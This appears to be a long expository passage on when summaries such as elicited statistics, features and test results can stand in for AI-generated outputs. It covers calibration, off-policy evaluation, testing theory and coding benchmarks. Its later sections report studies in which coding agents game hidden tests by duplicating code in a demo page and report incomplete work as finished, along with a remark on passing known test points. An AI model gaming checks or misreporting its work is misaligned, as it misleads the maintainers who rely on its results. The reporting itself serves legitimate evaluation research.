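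The **elicitation complexity** of a property is the smallest number of reported values, elicited together by some loss function, from which one can calculate the property. Without a restriction on the reports, a forecaster could encode a whole distribution in the digits of one real number, and every property would have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash therefore require that a set of equations in expected values determine the reports.

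The variance has complexity 2. No loss function elicits it directly. Suppose one distribution always gives 0 and another always gives 1. Both have zero variance, so a report of 0 would have to minimise expected loss under each. It would then also minimise expected loss under an equal mixture of the two, because the expected loss under the mixture is the average of the two expected losses. But the mixture has a variance of 0.25, so the forecaster would do best by giving a wrong answer. Reporting both the mean of y and the mean of y² is enough, because the variance is the second minus the square of the first.

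The complexity of a set of k different quantiles is k if the range of possible distributions is wide enough. A retailer who knows that the wholesale price will take one of ten values therefore needs ten quantiles.

Predicting how well the best action will do often takes one more number than identifying it. Frongillo and Kash prove that if k numbers determine the best action, then k + 1 are enough to determine its expected loss, and they give conditions under which k are not enough. With squared error, the best action is the mean and its expected loss is the variance.

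The retailer's highest achievable expected profit is (1 − c) times the average demand on the occasions when demand is below the order. At a price of 0.5, that average is 0.25 in the first store and 0.45 in the second, so the profits are 0.125 and 0.225. Financial regulators use a similar measure called expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and its complexity is 2. So a model that learns to predict the retailer's expected profit from observed demand generally has to track a quantile as well, even though the retailer could compare stores by expected profit alone.

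Some properties need almost the whole distribution. Suppose a randomised program can return any of 1,000 results, and a maintainer wants to know how likely two runs are to agree. That likelihood is the sum of the squared probabilities of the results. Its complexity is 999, the same as for the full distribution, because the 1,000 probabilities add up to 1 and so any 999 of them determine the last. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, also has complexity 999 here.

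The number of required reports drops to one if the loss function can use two runs at once. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, point out that whether two independent observations agree is a yes-or-no outcome, so the forecaster can simply report the probability that they agree. With two observations, the variance also needs only one report, because half their squared difference equals the variance on average. This works for a program, which can be run twice, but not for a law, which can't be enacted twice under the same conditions.

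### Same mean, different risk

A person's attitude to risk also affects which statistics suffice. Suppose four patches each automate a chore, and the outcome is the number of days of work saved over the next year, from 1 to 4. All four save 2.5 days on average. The outcome distributions for A and B come from Casalaina-Martin and colleagues.

Three maintainers have different utilities for y days saved. The risk-neutral one has utility y/4, so every day counts equally. The risk-averse one has utility √(y/4), so each extra day is worth less than the one before. The third must save at least two days to meet a deadline, and has utility 1 if y ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise.

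| Patch | Days saved | Variance | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 4, equally likely | 2.25 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.787 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 (25%) or 3 (75%) | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| D | 2 (75%) or 4 (25%) | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.780 | 1.00 |

The risk-neutral maintainer needs only the mean. A summary that reports only the mean puts A and B in one same-summary set, although the other two maintainers both prefer B. The residual spread among patches with a mean of 2.5 is 0.037 for the risk-averse maintainer and 0.50 for the one with the deadline.

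Adding the variance separates A from B but not C from D. For the risk-averse maintainer, this hardly matters, because C and D differ by only 0.006, and no two patches with the same mean and variance differ by more. But the maintainer with the deadline always succeeds with D and fails a quarter of the time with C. The mean and variance are sufficient for anyone whose utility is a quadratic function of the days saved.

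Reporting the probabilities of saving 1, 2 and 3 days would serve all three maintainers, and anyone else who cares only about the number of days saved. Three numbers are manageable, and they are enough because there are only four possible outcomes. If the forecaster knows that everyone using the summary is risk-neutral, the expected number of days saved is enough.

### Nonlinear utilities with many features

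When the family of utilities is large, decision calibration seems a natural alternative to full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that best responding to a decision-calibrated forecast gives the best worst-case result of any policy based on that forecast. But the earlier guarantees assumed that utility is linear in the outcome, which is not true of the risk-averse maintainer's utility.

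The usual solution is to replace the outcome with a finite list of features in which utility is linear. If utility is quadratic in a quantity y, the features are y and y². But if utility can depend on any combination of 100 yes-or-no indicators, the list needs 2¹⁰⁰ features. Even for a single quantity, a finite list may not be enough, for example when utility rises at one rate up to an unknown point and at another rate beyond it.

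Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, prove that checking decision calibration under exact best response takes at least on the order of √m samples, even with only two actions. Their proof compares two situations, each with m equally common predictions:

- In one, the outcome lies above or below the prediction at random each time, so the predictions are calibrated.
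- In the other, each prediction has its own fixed direction of error. The features are flexible enough that some user takes one action exactly when the prediction is too low and the other exactly when it is too high, so the predictions are not decision-calibrated for this family of users.

Checking whether a given predictor is decision-calibrated takes about √m cases, where m is the number of features, because a calibrated predictor can't be told apart from an uncalibrated one until the same prediction has come up twice. That is about 1,000 cases for a million features and about 10¹⁵ for 2¹⁰⁰ features. With infinitely many features, no finite sample is enough. The bound applies only to checking a given predictor, since always predicting the overall average guarantees decision calibration without any check.

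The dependence on m disappears if users respond more smoothly. In Tang and colleagues' version, a user chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), so actions with nearly equal predicted losses have nearly equal probabilities. With β set to 20 and the utilities given earlier for accepting, returning and rejecting, the first maintainer accepts 96% of the time when the predicted pass probability is 0.7. At 0.51, where accepting is only slightly better than returning, they accept 53% of the time and return 45%. The biased predictions were so hard to detect because a small change in the prediction could switch the action completely, which can't happen when users respond this way.

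Randomising sometimes means taking a worse action. At 0.7, this leaves the maintainer about 0.006 worse off on average, and Tang and colleagues use a general bound on this loss of (log |A| + 1)/β for |A| actions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) has the user round the prediction and then give the best response to the rounded value. Like randomising, this avoids an impossibility result that holds for exact best response.

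The summary can still be long even when the sample size does not depend on m. Tang and colleagues' predictor stores a list of past outcomes, with weights that depend on the current case. It estimates the loss from an action by calculating the user's loss for each of those outcomes and taking the weighted sum. The user sees one estimated loss per action, but someone with different aims would need a new calculation from the stored list.

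The number of actions still matters. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, the number of samples that suffices for checking is proportional to |A|²β⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the sizes of the losses and features. Keeping the bound on the extra loss from randomising at 0.1 requires β to be about 21 for three actions and about 102 for 10,000. By this formula, the number of samples that suffices is about six billion times larger for a maintainer choosing among 10,000 patches than for one who only accepts, returns or rejects a patch.

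## When can an output be replaced by a few of its features?

The guarantees so far need more data as the number of patches grows, partly because they treat patches as unrelated. In practice, a maintainer can learn about a new patch from how other patches that share recorded features with it turned out, such as the files they touch or whether they pass the tests.

### Estimating the value of untried patches

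A project might use its records of how well past patches turned out to estimate how good a new AI system's patches would be on average. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation, and Saito and Joachims work on it.

Let p₀(a) be the probability that the past authors write patch a, and p(a) the probability that the new AI system writes it. The standard method multiplies each recorded result by the weight w(a) = p(a)/p₀(a) and averages the products. This estimate is right on average, as long as the past authors had some chance of writing every patch that the new system might write.

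But a single estimate can be far off when there are many possible patches. Suppose the past authors were equally likely to write any of 10,000 patches, and the new system always writes one particular patch, worth 0.7. That patch gets a weight of 10,000 and every other patch gets 0. In a sample of 10,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the patch is missing, which gives an estimate of 0, a 37% chance that it appears once, which gives 0.7, and a 26% chance that it appears more than once, which gives 1.4 or more. In Saito and Joachims' simulations with a fixed number of records, the variance of the standard estimate rose more than 300-fold as the number of options increased from 10 to 5,000.

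The weights are even more extreme for text, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight of the whole text is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five language-model set-ups using reweighted records. After they evened out the weights, the method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about as good as guessing. They attribute this to the old model rarely writing the kind of answer that the new ones typically write.

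Saito and Joachims weight records by their features instead. If z is a patch's features, each record gets the weight w(z) = p(z)/p₀(z). Suppose the 10,000 patches in the example fall into ten equal groups, and every patch in the new system's group is worth 0.7. The weight for that group is only 10, about 1,000 records contribute to the estimate, and the estimate is usually within 0.04 of the truth.

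This works if patches have **no direct effect** on the result beyond their features, so that the residual spread is zero. The past authors must also have had some chance of producing every combination of features that the new system produces, but this condition is much easier to meet for features than for whole patches. In the simulations, the standard method's mean squared error was 1.4 times the feature-based method's when there were 10 options, and 12 times when there were 5,000.

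### When the features miss something

If patches with the same features differ in value, the feature-based estimate can be biased. For a single reported fault, Saito and Joachims' formula for the bias is

Bias = Σ_z p₀(z) Σ_{a<b} p₀(a | z) · p₀(b | z) · [V(a) − V(b)] · [w(b) − w(a)],

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of patches. It multiplies three factors:

- p₀(a | z) · p₀(b | z) measures how much doubt the features leave about which patch a past author wrote. It is close to 0 if the features nearly identify the patch.
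- V(a) − V(b) is the direct effect, the difference in value between two patches with the same features.
- w(b) − w(a) measures how differently the two sources favour one patch over the other. It is 0 for every pair if the source has not changed.

For example, take two kinds of patch that both pass the tests, one sound and the other not, and suppose the only recorded feature is the test result:

| Patches that pass | Value | Share, past authors | Share, new AI | Weight |
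|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| Unsound | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

Every patch from either source passes, so the weight for "passes" is 1 and the estimate is simply the past average, 0.9. The new system's patches are actually worth 0.1 on average. The formula gives the difference:

0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0) × (9 − 1/9) = 0.8.

The prediction of 0.9 was perfectly calibrated for the past authors, but it fails here because the patches come from a different source. With the utilities in the first table, and soundness in place of passing tests, a maintainer who trusts the prediction accepts every patch and gets an average utility of 0.10, while rejecting every patch would have given 0.47. These shares are invented, and how often real patches pass their tests without being sound would have to be measured.

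With two kinds of patch, the formula simplifies to the change in the share of sound patches times the difference in value, or (0.9 − 0.1) × (1 − 0) = 0.8. The bias can never exceed the residual spread, because within each set of outputs that share a summary, the old and new averages both lie between the lowest and highest values. If the residual spread is small, the bias therefore stays small under any change of source.

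Saito and Joachims note that bias is also small when the features nearly identify the output. But the features may nearly identify past patches only because the past authors wrote very few of one kind. If 99.9% of their passing patches were sound, the product p₀(a | z) · p₀(b | z) falls from 0.09 to about 0.001, but the weight on unsound patches rises to 900 and the bias increases slightly, to 0.899. The features also need to separate sound from unsound patches in the new source's output.

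Recording more features usually reduces the bias but increases the variance, because a list long enough to identify every patch brings back the original weights. In a simulation where 20 yes-or-no features fully determined the expected result, the feature-based estimate was most accurate with four of them hidden. Leaving out features that affect the result can therefore improve the estimate when data is limited.

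Checking a few outputs from the new source can reveal whether the features miss something important. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap AI judge's scores against GPT-5's ratings of answers from one set-up, then tested whether the calibrated scores matched GPT-5's ratings on average for other set-ups. The scores passed this test for three of them, including a stronger model and a different prompt, but failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 rated that model's answers 0.31 lower on average than the calibrated scores predicted.

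In the patch example, a reviewer who examined 20 of the new system's patches would find about two sound ones, not the 18 that the summary predicts. This check takes little effort and would catch a large error. But it tests only the average, so it could miss a score that overrates some patches and underrates others by the same amount.

### Adding a term for the output itself

Later methods try to model the direct effect. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) splits an output's value into a part shared with its group and a residual specific to that output. For a film, the shared part might be how much a user likes the genre, and the residual how much better or worse this film is than others in the genre.

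Their estimate uses a model m(a) that takes the whole output as input. It subtracts the model's predictions from the past results, averages these errors using the group weights, and adds the model's average prediction for the new source. For the estimate to be unbiased, the model only needs to correctly predict the differences in value between outputs in the same group, not the values themselves. Saito and colleagues call this condition local correctness.

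In the patch example, suppose the model predicts 0.5 for sound patches and −0.5 for unsound ones. Both predictions are 0.5 too low, so the difference between them, 1, is correct. The average prediction for the new system is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4, and adding the 0.5 by which past results exceeded the predictions gives the correct estimate, 0.1. If the model had put the difference at only 0.5, the bias would have been 0.4, half of what it was without the model. In general, the bias formula is the same except that the model's error about V(a) − V(b) replaces the difference itself.

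*Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) analyses a nearly identical estimator and shows that it is unbiased if either the no-direct-effect assumption holds or the model predicts every value exactly. Neither is likely for code, so the weaker requirement of local correctness is helpful. *POTEC* (Saito, Yao and Joachims, 2023) also relies on local correctness, but for choosing outputs. Its method uses reweighted records to learn which group to pick, then picks the output in that group with the highest predicted residual.

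Somebody has to train a model to tell sound patches from unsound ones using more than the test result, which is harder when unsound patches are rare. A set of 1,000 past records would include about 100 unsound patches if 10% were unsound, but only about one if 0.1% were. The summary also becomes harder to interpret because one of its numbers now depends on the whole text.

When nobody knows which features matter, a model can learn them from the records. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict results, then uses its internal representation of each option as the features instead of relying on its predictions. With 1,000 options and 1,000 records, the mean squared error was 0.55, compared with 0.70 for ordinary reweighting and 62.3 for the model's own predictions. In this experiment the model learned a separate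 representation for each option on a fixed list. A newly written patch would not be on that list, so its features would have to come from its text.

### Features of language outputs

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) adds a residual term for text. It aims to evaluate a newer model without collecting new human ratings, using existing ratings of an older model's answers. AI judges can score both sets of answers, but they make mistakes. A common correction adds the judges' average error on the old answers to their average score for the new ones. This is biased if the judges err differently on the two sets.

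Xiang and colleagues reweight the old answers before averaging the errors. They represent each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and choose weights so that the weighted old embeddings match the new ones as closely as possible.

Suppose an AI judge gives every passing patch 0.9. Its score is 0.1 too low for sound patches and 0.9 too high for unsound ones, and these errors average to zero across the past authors' patches. If the embeddings separate the two kinds, reweighting gives a correction of 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8, and the estimate falls from 0.9 to the correct 0.1. If both kinds have the same embeddings, the correction is still zero. The method therefore needs its own version of the no-direct-effect assumption, namely that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes smoothly with it.

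The method worked fairly well on real data. Xiang and colleagues used it to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models, with a majority vote of small models as the judge. Its average error was 0.029, compared with 0.124 for the common correction. The advantage was smaller in a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 800 rated answers, where the errors were 0.083 and 0.113.

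More ratings may reduce the error only slowly. Part of the error bound in Xiang and colleagues' theorem shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of ratings and d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the embeddings really vary. If d₀ is 10, halving this part takes 1,024 times as many ratings.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, pool feedback from sentences with similar embeddings to learn which of 1,000 prompts to use when a language model writes a film description for a particular user. On 50,000 simulated records, their method improved the descriptions about five times as much as other methods did on average. Bias arises mainly because sentences with similar embeddings can still differ in value. Pooling over a smaller neighbourhood of sentences reduces this bias but leaves fewer records to average over.

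Pooling results from similar outputs seems more promising for film descriptions than for code. Changing one word rarely makes a description much less appealing, but changing one character can break a patch. If an embedding placed the working and broken versions close together, their results would be pooled.

### Finding the best output

All these estimates concern the average output from a source. A maintainer who wants the best of a very large number of patches has a harder problem, even if the features are good.

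In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) assume that each option has d numerical features and that some weighted sum of them predicts every option's value to within ε. The searcher doesn't know the weights, but can examine options one at a time to learn their exact values.

If the weights were known, choosing the option with the highest prediction would lose at most 2ε, by the same argument as for any summary with an error bound. Finding the weights makes this harder. Lattimore and colleagues prove that examining at most

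4d log log d + 16

well-chosen options is enough to find one within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this means at most about 7,750 examinations and a loss of about 0.09. With known weights, the loss would be at most 0.002.

The square root appears because small errors can add up. The method predicts each remaining option's value as a weighted sum of the examined options' values, using positive and negative weights. The absolute values of these weights can total √(2d), or about 45 for 1,000 features. With weights that large, if every examined value is off by 0.001 in the least favourable direction, the prediction is off by about 0.045. The option's own deviation adds another 0.001. The total then doubles, as it does for any error bound.

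Doing much better can take exponentially many examinations. For some sets of features, Lattimore and colleagues show that guaranteeing an option within δ of the best takes at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

examinations on average. For δ = 0.002, with the same d and ε, this is about 1.8 × 10¹³.

The proof relies on the fact that a 1,000-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Each option is given its own direction as its features. One option is worth slightly more than 0, and the rest are worth 0. Whichever option is best, some set of weights predicts its value correctly and gives nearly 0 for all the others. The features are therefore consistent with any option being the best. Examining an option worth 0 rules out only that option, so the searcher has to examine about half of the options on average.

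The lower bound depends on ε and δ only through their ratio. If the features are accurate to within 0.05, finding an option within 0.1 of the best can therefore also take 1.8 × 10¹³ examinations. The guarantee for the search that needs fewer examinations is useless in this case, because it allows a loss of 4.6 and utility is never above 1.

These results are less useful for smaller problems. For a maintainer with 10,000 patches, making 7,750 examinations would save little over examining every patch. With 20 features and ε = 0.001, though, about 104 examinations are enough for a loss of at most 0.015. The two bounds are also far apart. For 1,000 features and a loss of 0.01, the lower bound is less than two examinations, so it does not rule out a much better method.

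### Why average accuracy is easier

Ordinary machine learning avoids the factor of √d because its task is easier. Lattimore and colleagues consider a model that learns from n randomly chosen options and then predicts the values of others chosen in the same way. Under reasonable conditions, its mean squared error is of order d/n + ε². With enough data, the typical error is therefore of order ε, however many features there are.

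In the example with one special option, a model that predicts 0 for everything has a negligible average error because it is wrong about only one option in more than 10¹³, but that is the option the maintainer is looking for. Selecting the best option is like switching to a new source that always produces that option, which the records almost certainly don't contain. The problem gets worse if someone deliberately searches for options with high predicted values, because they are then also searching for the model's errors.

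Summarising an output by a few of its features might be easier if only a few features matter. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, consider the case where s of the d features determine the prediction, but nobody knows which ones. They reach a loss of order ε with about (1/ε)^s examinations for each possible choice of s features. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is a million examinations if one feature matters, 5 × 10¹¹ if two do and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ if three do. Accepting a loss of order sε reduces the number to a polynomial in s/ε, which is a much better tradeoff when s is small.

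The worst case also need not occur, because a model's value estimates can be badly wrong and still lead to good choices. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two options worth 20 and 18. The model has one feature, which is 3 for the first option and 1 for the second, so its prediction for the first is always three times its prediction for the second. Every weight leaves at least one prediction off by at least 8.5, but any weight fitted to the observed values correctly ranks the first option higher. If the values were 18 and 20 instead, the fitted model would still rank the first option higher, and relying on it would lose 2 every time, however much data was used to fit it.

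## Can test results stand for generated code?

Test results are probably the most common summary of a patch. A test runs the program on some input and compares the output with the expected output. Every patch that passes all the tests gets the same summary, so test results are a good guide only if these patches are worth about the same.

### What a finite set of tests can prove

Tests alone prove nothing about inputs that nobody tested. For any correct program and any list of test inputs, there is another program that passes the same tests but gives wrong answers on every other input. To prove a program correct with finitely many tests, we must already know something about it that rules out this kind of failure.

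A finite set of tests can show that a program is correct if there is a known limit on the program's memory. A **finite-state machine** has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and next input determine its output and next state. In 1978 Tsun Chow described the W-method, which produces a finite list of tests from a description of the correct machine and a limit, m, on the number of states in the implementation. An implementation within that limit that passes every test behaves correctly on all input sequences, however long.

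Take a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it. A push does nothing if it is locked, and otherwise lets one person through and locks it again. If the implementation has at most two states, three tests are enough, each starting from a freshly reset turnstile:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Together, the tests apply a coin and a push in each state, then use another push to identify the state the turnstile has reached.

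With a third state, the turnstile could record a second coin and let two people through. This version passes all three tests but fails on the sequence coin, coin, push, push. Allowing for a third state takes six tests, and every further state doubles the number, so ten extra states take 3,072. A program with a single 32-bit counter can have over four billion states, which would require far too many tests to run.

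Code that computes a polynomial needs far fewer tests. Suppose the correct answer and the generated code's output are both polynomials in the inputs, of degree at most 10. (Anyone can confirm this about the output of short code that only adds and multiplies.) If the code is wrong, the difference between the two is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 10. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero at a random point with probability at most d/|S|, where S is the set of values from which we pick each input. With 1,000 values, wrong code passes one random test with probability at most 1% and three independent tests with probability at most one in a million, however many inputs there are. If there is only one input, passing tests at 11 different values proves the code correct, because a nonzero difference can have at most 10 roots.

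The random points must stay unknown until the code is finished. An AI system that knew the three points a, b and c could add (x − a)(x − b)(x − c) to the right answer and pass every time.

William Howden proved in 1976 that no computable procedure can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests that the program passes only if it is correct. A short proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program M, we can write a program Q that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If Q is supposed to always return 0, it is correct exactly when M never stops. Q always finishes, so if a procedure could produce such tests for every program, we could run the tests for Q and find out whether M ever stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

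There is always some set of tests that would show whether a program is correct, though. If the program is wrong, the set only has to include one input on which it fails, and if the program is right, any set will do. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart identified two properties that a rule for choosing tests needs in order to find such a set. The rule must be **reliable**, so that the program either passes every test set the rule allows or fails every one, and **valid**, so that a wrong program fails at least one of those sets.

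Suppose a program should double a number but squares it instead. The rule "test any one number" is valid but not reliable, because 0 and 2 give the right answer and other numbers don't. The rule "test 0 and 2" is reliable but not valid. "Test any three different numbers" is both, because x² equals 2x only at 0 and 2. But we know that three numbers are enough only because we know what the mistake is.

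### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

For an ordinary patch, passing the tests is evidence but not proof, and how strong that evidence is has to be measured. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which models with high test scores often wrote patches that maintainers would not accept.

In an experiment reported in March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Most of these patches had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided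 the merge rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the reported fault at all.

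If half of the patches that pass their tests are worth merging, accepting and returning a passing patch both have an average utility of 0.50, so a pass doesn't show which is better. These averages use the utilities in the first table, with "worth merging" in place of "tests would pass". A maintainer who treats a pass as proof that a patch is worth merging accepts every passing patch and expects a utility of 1 from each.

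The experiment has several limitations. Merge decisions are a noisy measure of a patch's value, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows. The maintainers thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned details. The maintainers also could not run the projects' automatic checks. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to comments, and the researchers expect better prompting to solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, which is well behind current models.

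Failing the tests was a more reliable sign. The maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But this depends on the quality of the tests. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, engineers and AI agents judged about 30% of the 731 tasks to be broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct patches. Others checked so little that incomplete patches could pass.

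For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero. In late October 2026, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) listed scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, so they are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

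The new version also separated models that had looked similar. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the previous version and 18.9 points behind on the new one. The new criteria are stricter and the tasks are larger, so it's unclear which change widened the gap.

Some requirements have no effect on what the program does. In one task, Lu and colleagues asked for a function that prints warnings to the error stream. A good solution passes an entire multi-line warning through this function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The printed text is identical, so no test of the output can distinguish the two versions. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, Claude's version will split every multi-line warning between the file and the error stream.

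### The same score with and without a working library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) give a direct example of a same-summary set in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library (code that other programs can reuse) in a different web framework.

They scored each attempt with 222 hidden tests that operate the table in a browser. Because a library displays nothing by itself, the tests need a demo page that uses it. Some agents had no access to the tests. Others could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of the runs with access also included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

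Ma and colleagues then checked four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for cases where the demo page had its own copy of a part and the library's version was unused or missing. The table shows all 18 runs, and the three runs in each row are in the same order in both columns.

| Access to tests | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Parts unused or missing, out of 4 |
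|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the instruction | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the instruction | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without it | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Without it | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222. In four of these, the demo page used the library for all four parts. In the other seven, at least one part was unused or missing, and one agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library.

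To confirm this, Ma and colleagues used **ablation**, disabling a component to see what changes. They replaced the column-resizing code in two libraries with code that does nothing. Both attempts had scored 222, including 29 out of 29 on the resizing tests. After the change, 12 of the 29 tests failed for the library that its demo page used, but all 29 still passed for the other, because its demo page was running its own copy. The same thing happened with all twelve unused parts they disabled.

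These two attempts have the same result on all 222 tests, so neither the total score nor the individual results can distinguish them. An agent that can run the tests and keep working until they pass will nearly always end up with the same pattern of results, out of 2²²² (about 10⁶⁷) possible patterns, so the results are no longer much use for telling how its attempts differ.

The size of the residual spread depends on what the maintainer wants. The two attempts are worth about the same to someone who needs only the demo page, but only one of them works for someone who needs to resize columns in another program. This second person would also be better off with the GPT attempt that scored 173 than with the one that scored 221 and had no library, so a higher-scoring attempt can be less useful. Adding four yes-or-no answers to the summary, one for each part of the library, would solve this particular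 problem.

The tests were fair in that a correct library with a suitable demo page passes all of them. But the source of the code changed, as in the bias formula for features, and a high score from an agent that can run the tests doesn't mean the same thing as a high score from one that can't.

The experiment covered 18 runs on a single task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The agents' reports did not reveal the problem. The agent that delivered only one file reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed.

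*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a smaller case from Django, a web framework. A wrapper around an output stream ignored the flush command, which sends any waiting text immediately. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and checks whether the stream received a flush at any point.

A patch by Qwen3-Coder, a small open model, flushed after every write but left the flush command broken. A patch by Devstral, another small model, repaired the command. Both patches passed testing. Gao points out that nobody deciding from these results alone could tell the patches apart. A better test easily distinguishes them by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command.

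### Tests that agents write for themselves

When nobody has prepared hidden tests, the maintainer may have only the results of the agent's own tests, which are a much weaker guide. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to build 73 software features in stages, and ran hidden tests after each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. In those stages, the new code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when the agent's own tests had failed and 50.4% over all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, the rates were 68.6% when its own tests passed and 68.1% when they failed.

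Under the utilities in the first table, the agent's self-test results add little. A maintainer who cares only about the hidden tests and knows only the overall pass rate of 50.4% does best to accept everything. Learning the self-test results changes that decision only in the 14% of stages where the agent's tests failed, because returning that code has a utility of 0.490 and accepting it has a utility of 0.452. The average gain is about 0.005 per stage, compared with about 0.25 from knowing the hidden results in advance.

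An agent that has misunderstood a request can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests had addressed every requirement and passed, and no earlier failure explained the result. In over half of them, the cause was faulty logic or a misread specification. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, since in a sample of 60 of these stages, the specifications or the existing code always gave grounds for the expected result.

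The agents also dismissed 321 of 367 failing self-tests as unrelated or as older problems, but they had checked only 23 of those 321 by running the same test on the original code.

Many agent-written tests also check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files made by five coding agents up to July 2025. About 80% contained no explicit check of the program's results or only a weak one, such as whether a result exists. That figure may overstate the problem, because a file that an agent modified may already have contained strong checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

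A test that checks nothing passes unless the program crashes, so it often passes on the unfixed code too. Such a test adds nothing to the summary. FrontierCode therefore runs an agent's new tests on the original faulty code and requires them to fail.

Agents often keep working after their tests pass, but this does not reliably fix the remaining faults. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models in *Done, But Still Working* and compared intermediate patches with the final ones. In one set-up, stopping soon after a pass would have lowered the success rate on hidden tests by 0.3 points, because the agent rarely changed its patch afterwards. In another, the agent changed its patch four times as often, and stopping early would have lowered the rate by 2.8 points. But for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

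Asking a second AI system for a review helps only slightly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations and were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the incorrect code, while the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. No model's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct code than for incorrect code.

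If a reviewer accepts 92% of correct code and 77% of incorrect code, its approval raises the chance that the code is correct from 50% to 54%. Reporting "54%" instead of "accept" makes the prediction calibrated, but the prediction still barely separates correct code from incorrect code. These were difficult cases, though, because an agent had already submitted every incorrect implementation as finished.

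### When later work depends on the patch

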